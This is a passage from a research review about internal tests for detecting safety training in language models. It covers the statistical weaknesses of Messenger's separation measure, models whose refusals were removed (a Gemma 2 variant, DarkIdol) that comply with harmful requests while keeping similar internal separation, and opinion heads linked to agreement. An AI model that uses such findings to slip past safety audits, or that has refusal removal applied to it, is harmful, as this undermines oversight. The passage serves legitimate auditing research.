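Both base models in the study had low values, and so did two Dolphin models, which had learned to follow instructions from data that contained no refusals. This suggests that the measure responds to safety training specifically, not to post-training in general. But when Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, only 10 of the results matched the models' labels. He argues that the label was wrong in two of the four mismatches. One of these was the Mistral chat model,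 whose developer had apparently given it little effective safety training.

The width of the intervals is a bigger problem. Messenger measured three safety concepts in each model, and the median 95 per cent interval was 3.4 units wide, almost as large as the passing threshold. 62 per cent of the intervals included that threshold. The estimates also tend to be too high, because the test selects the layer and direction that best separate the same few requests used to calculate the score. One Llama model scored 8.37, above the top of its interval.

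A large separation is also a poor guide to behaviour. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a larger separation than Gemma's but complied with far more requests. Across all 14 models, separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.55, but the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3 8B refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones that sounded dangerous, so it must have distinguished them somehow. Messenger's claim that models without safety training never learned to represent harmful and harmless content separately is therefore too strong. Low separation along one direction means only that measuring along that direction did not reveal a clear difference.

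At best, such a test can suggest that a model's safety training is missing or altered. It cannot show which topics the training covered, how many examples the developer used, or at what stage they were added.

### Why similar internals can have different causes

When a base model and its chat version share a mechanism, the natural explanation is that the chat model inherited it, because it started from the base model's weights. The base model may still have learned the mechanism from instruction-like text in mid-training. Similarity between chat models from different families is much weaker evidence of where a mechanism came from. Chen and colleagues found opinion heads in the chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but compared only Llama with its base model. Mistral's and Gemma's heads may also come from pretraining text, in which people often agree with each other. Their developers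 may instead have strengthened the heads by using human ratings that favoured agreement, or by training on responses from the same stronger model. Networks trained to solve the same problem can also develop similar solutions independently.

Models with similar internal measurements can still differ in training and behaviour. The ordinary Gemma 2 chat model and the version with its refusals removed had nearly the same separation at every layer that Messenger tested, yet the ordinary model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests and the modified version with all of them. The direction that separated the requests had rotated, which he could see only by comparing the modified version with the original. DarkIdol kept both the separation and the direction of the Llama chat model, yet complied with nearly everything.

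A large internal change is no better evidence of what a model has learned. In Laubrock's training study, training on random labels reorganised the activations at the last token more than training on ordinary conversations did, although the answers barely changed. On the newspaper segments, exchanging probes between the base and fine-tuned models lowered d′ in the upper layers by 0.86 after training with random labels, compared with 0.22 after training without added judgements. To find out whether two assistants share a mechanism for the same reason, researchers would have to change the suspected training data for each and check whether the mechanism changes.
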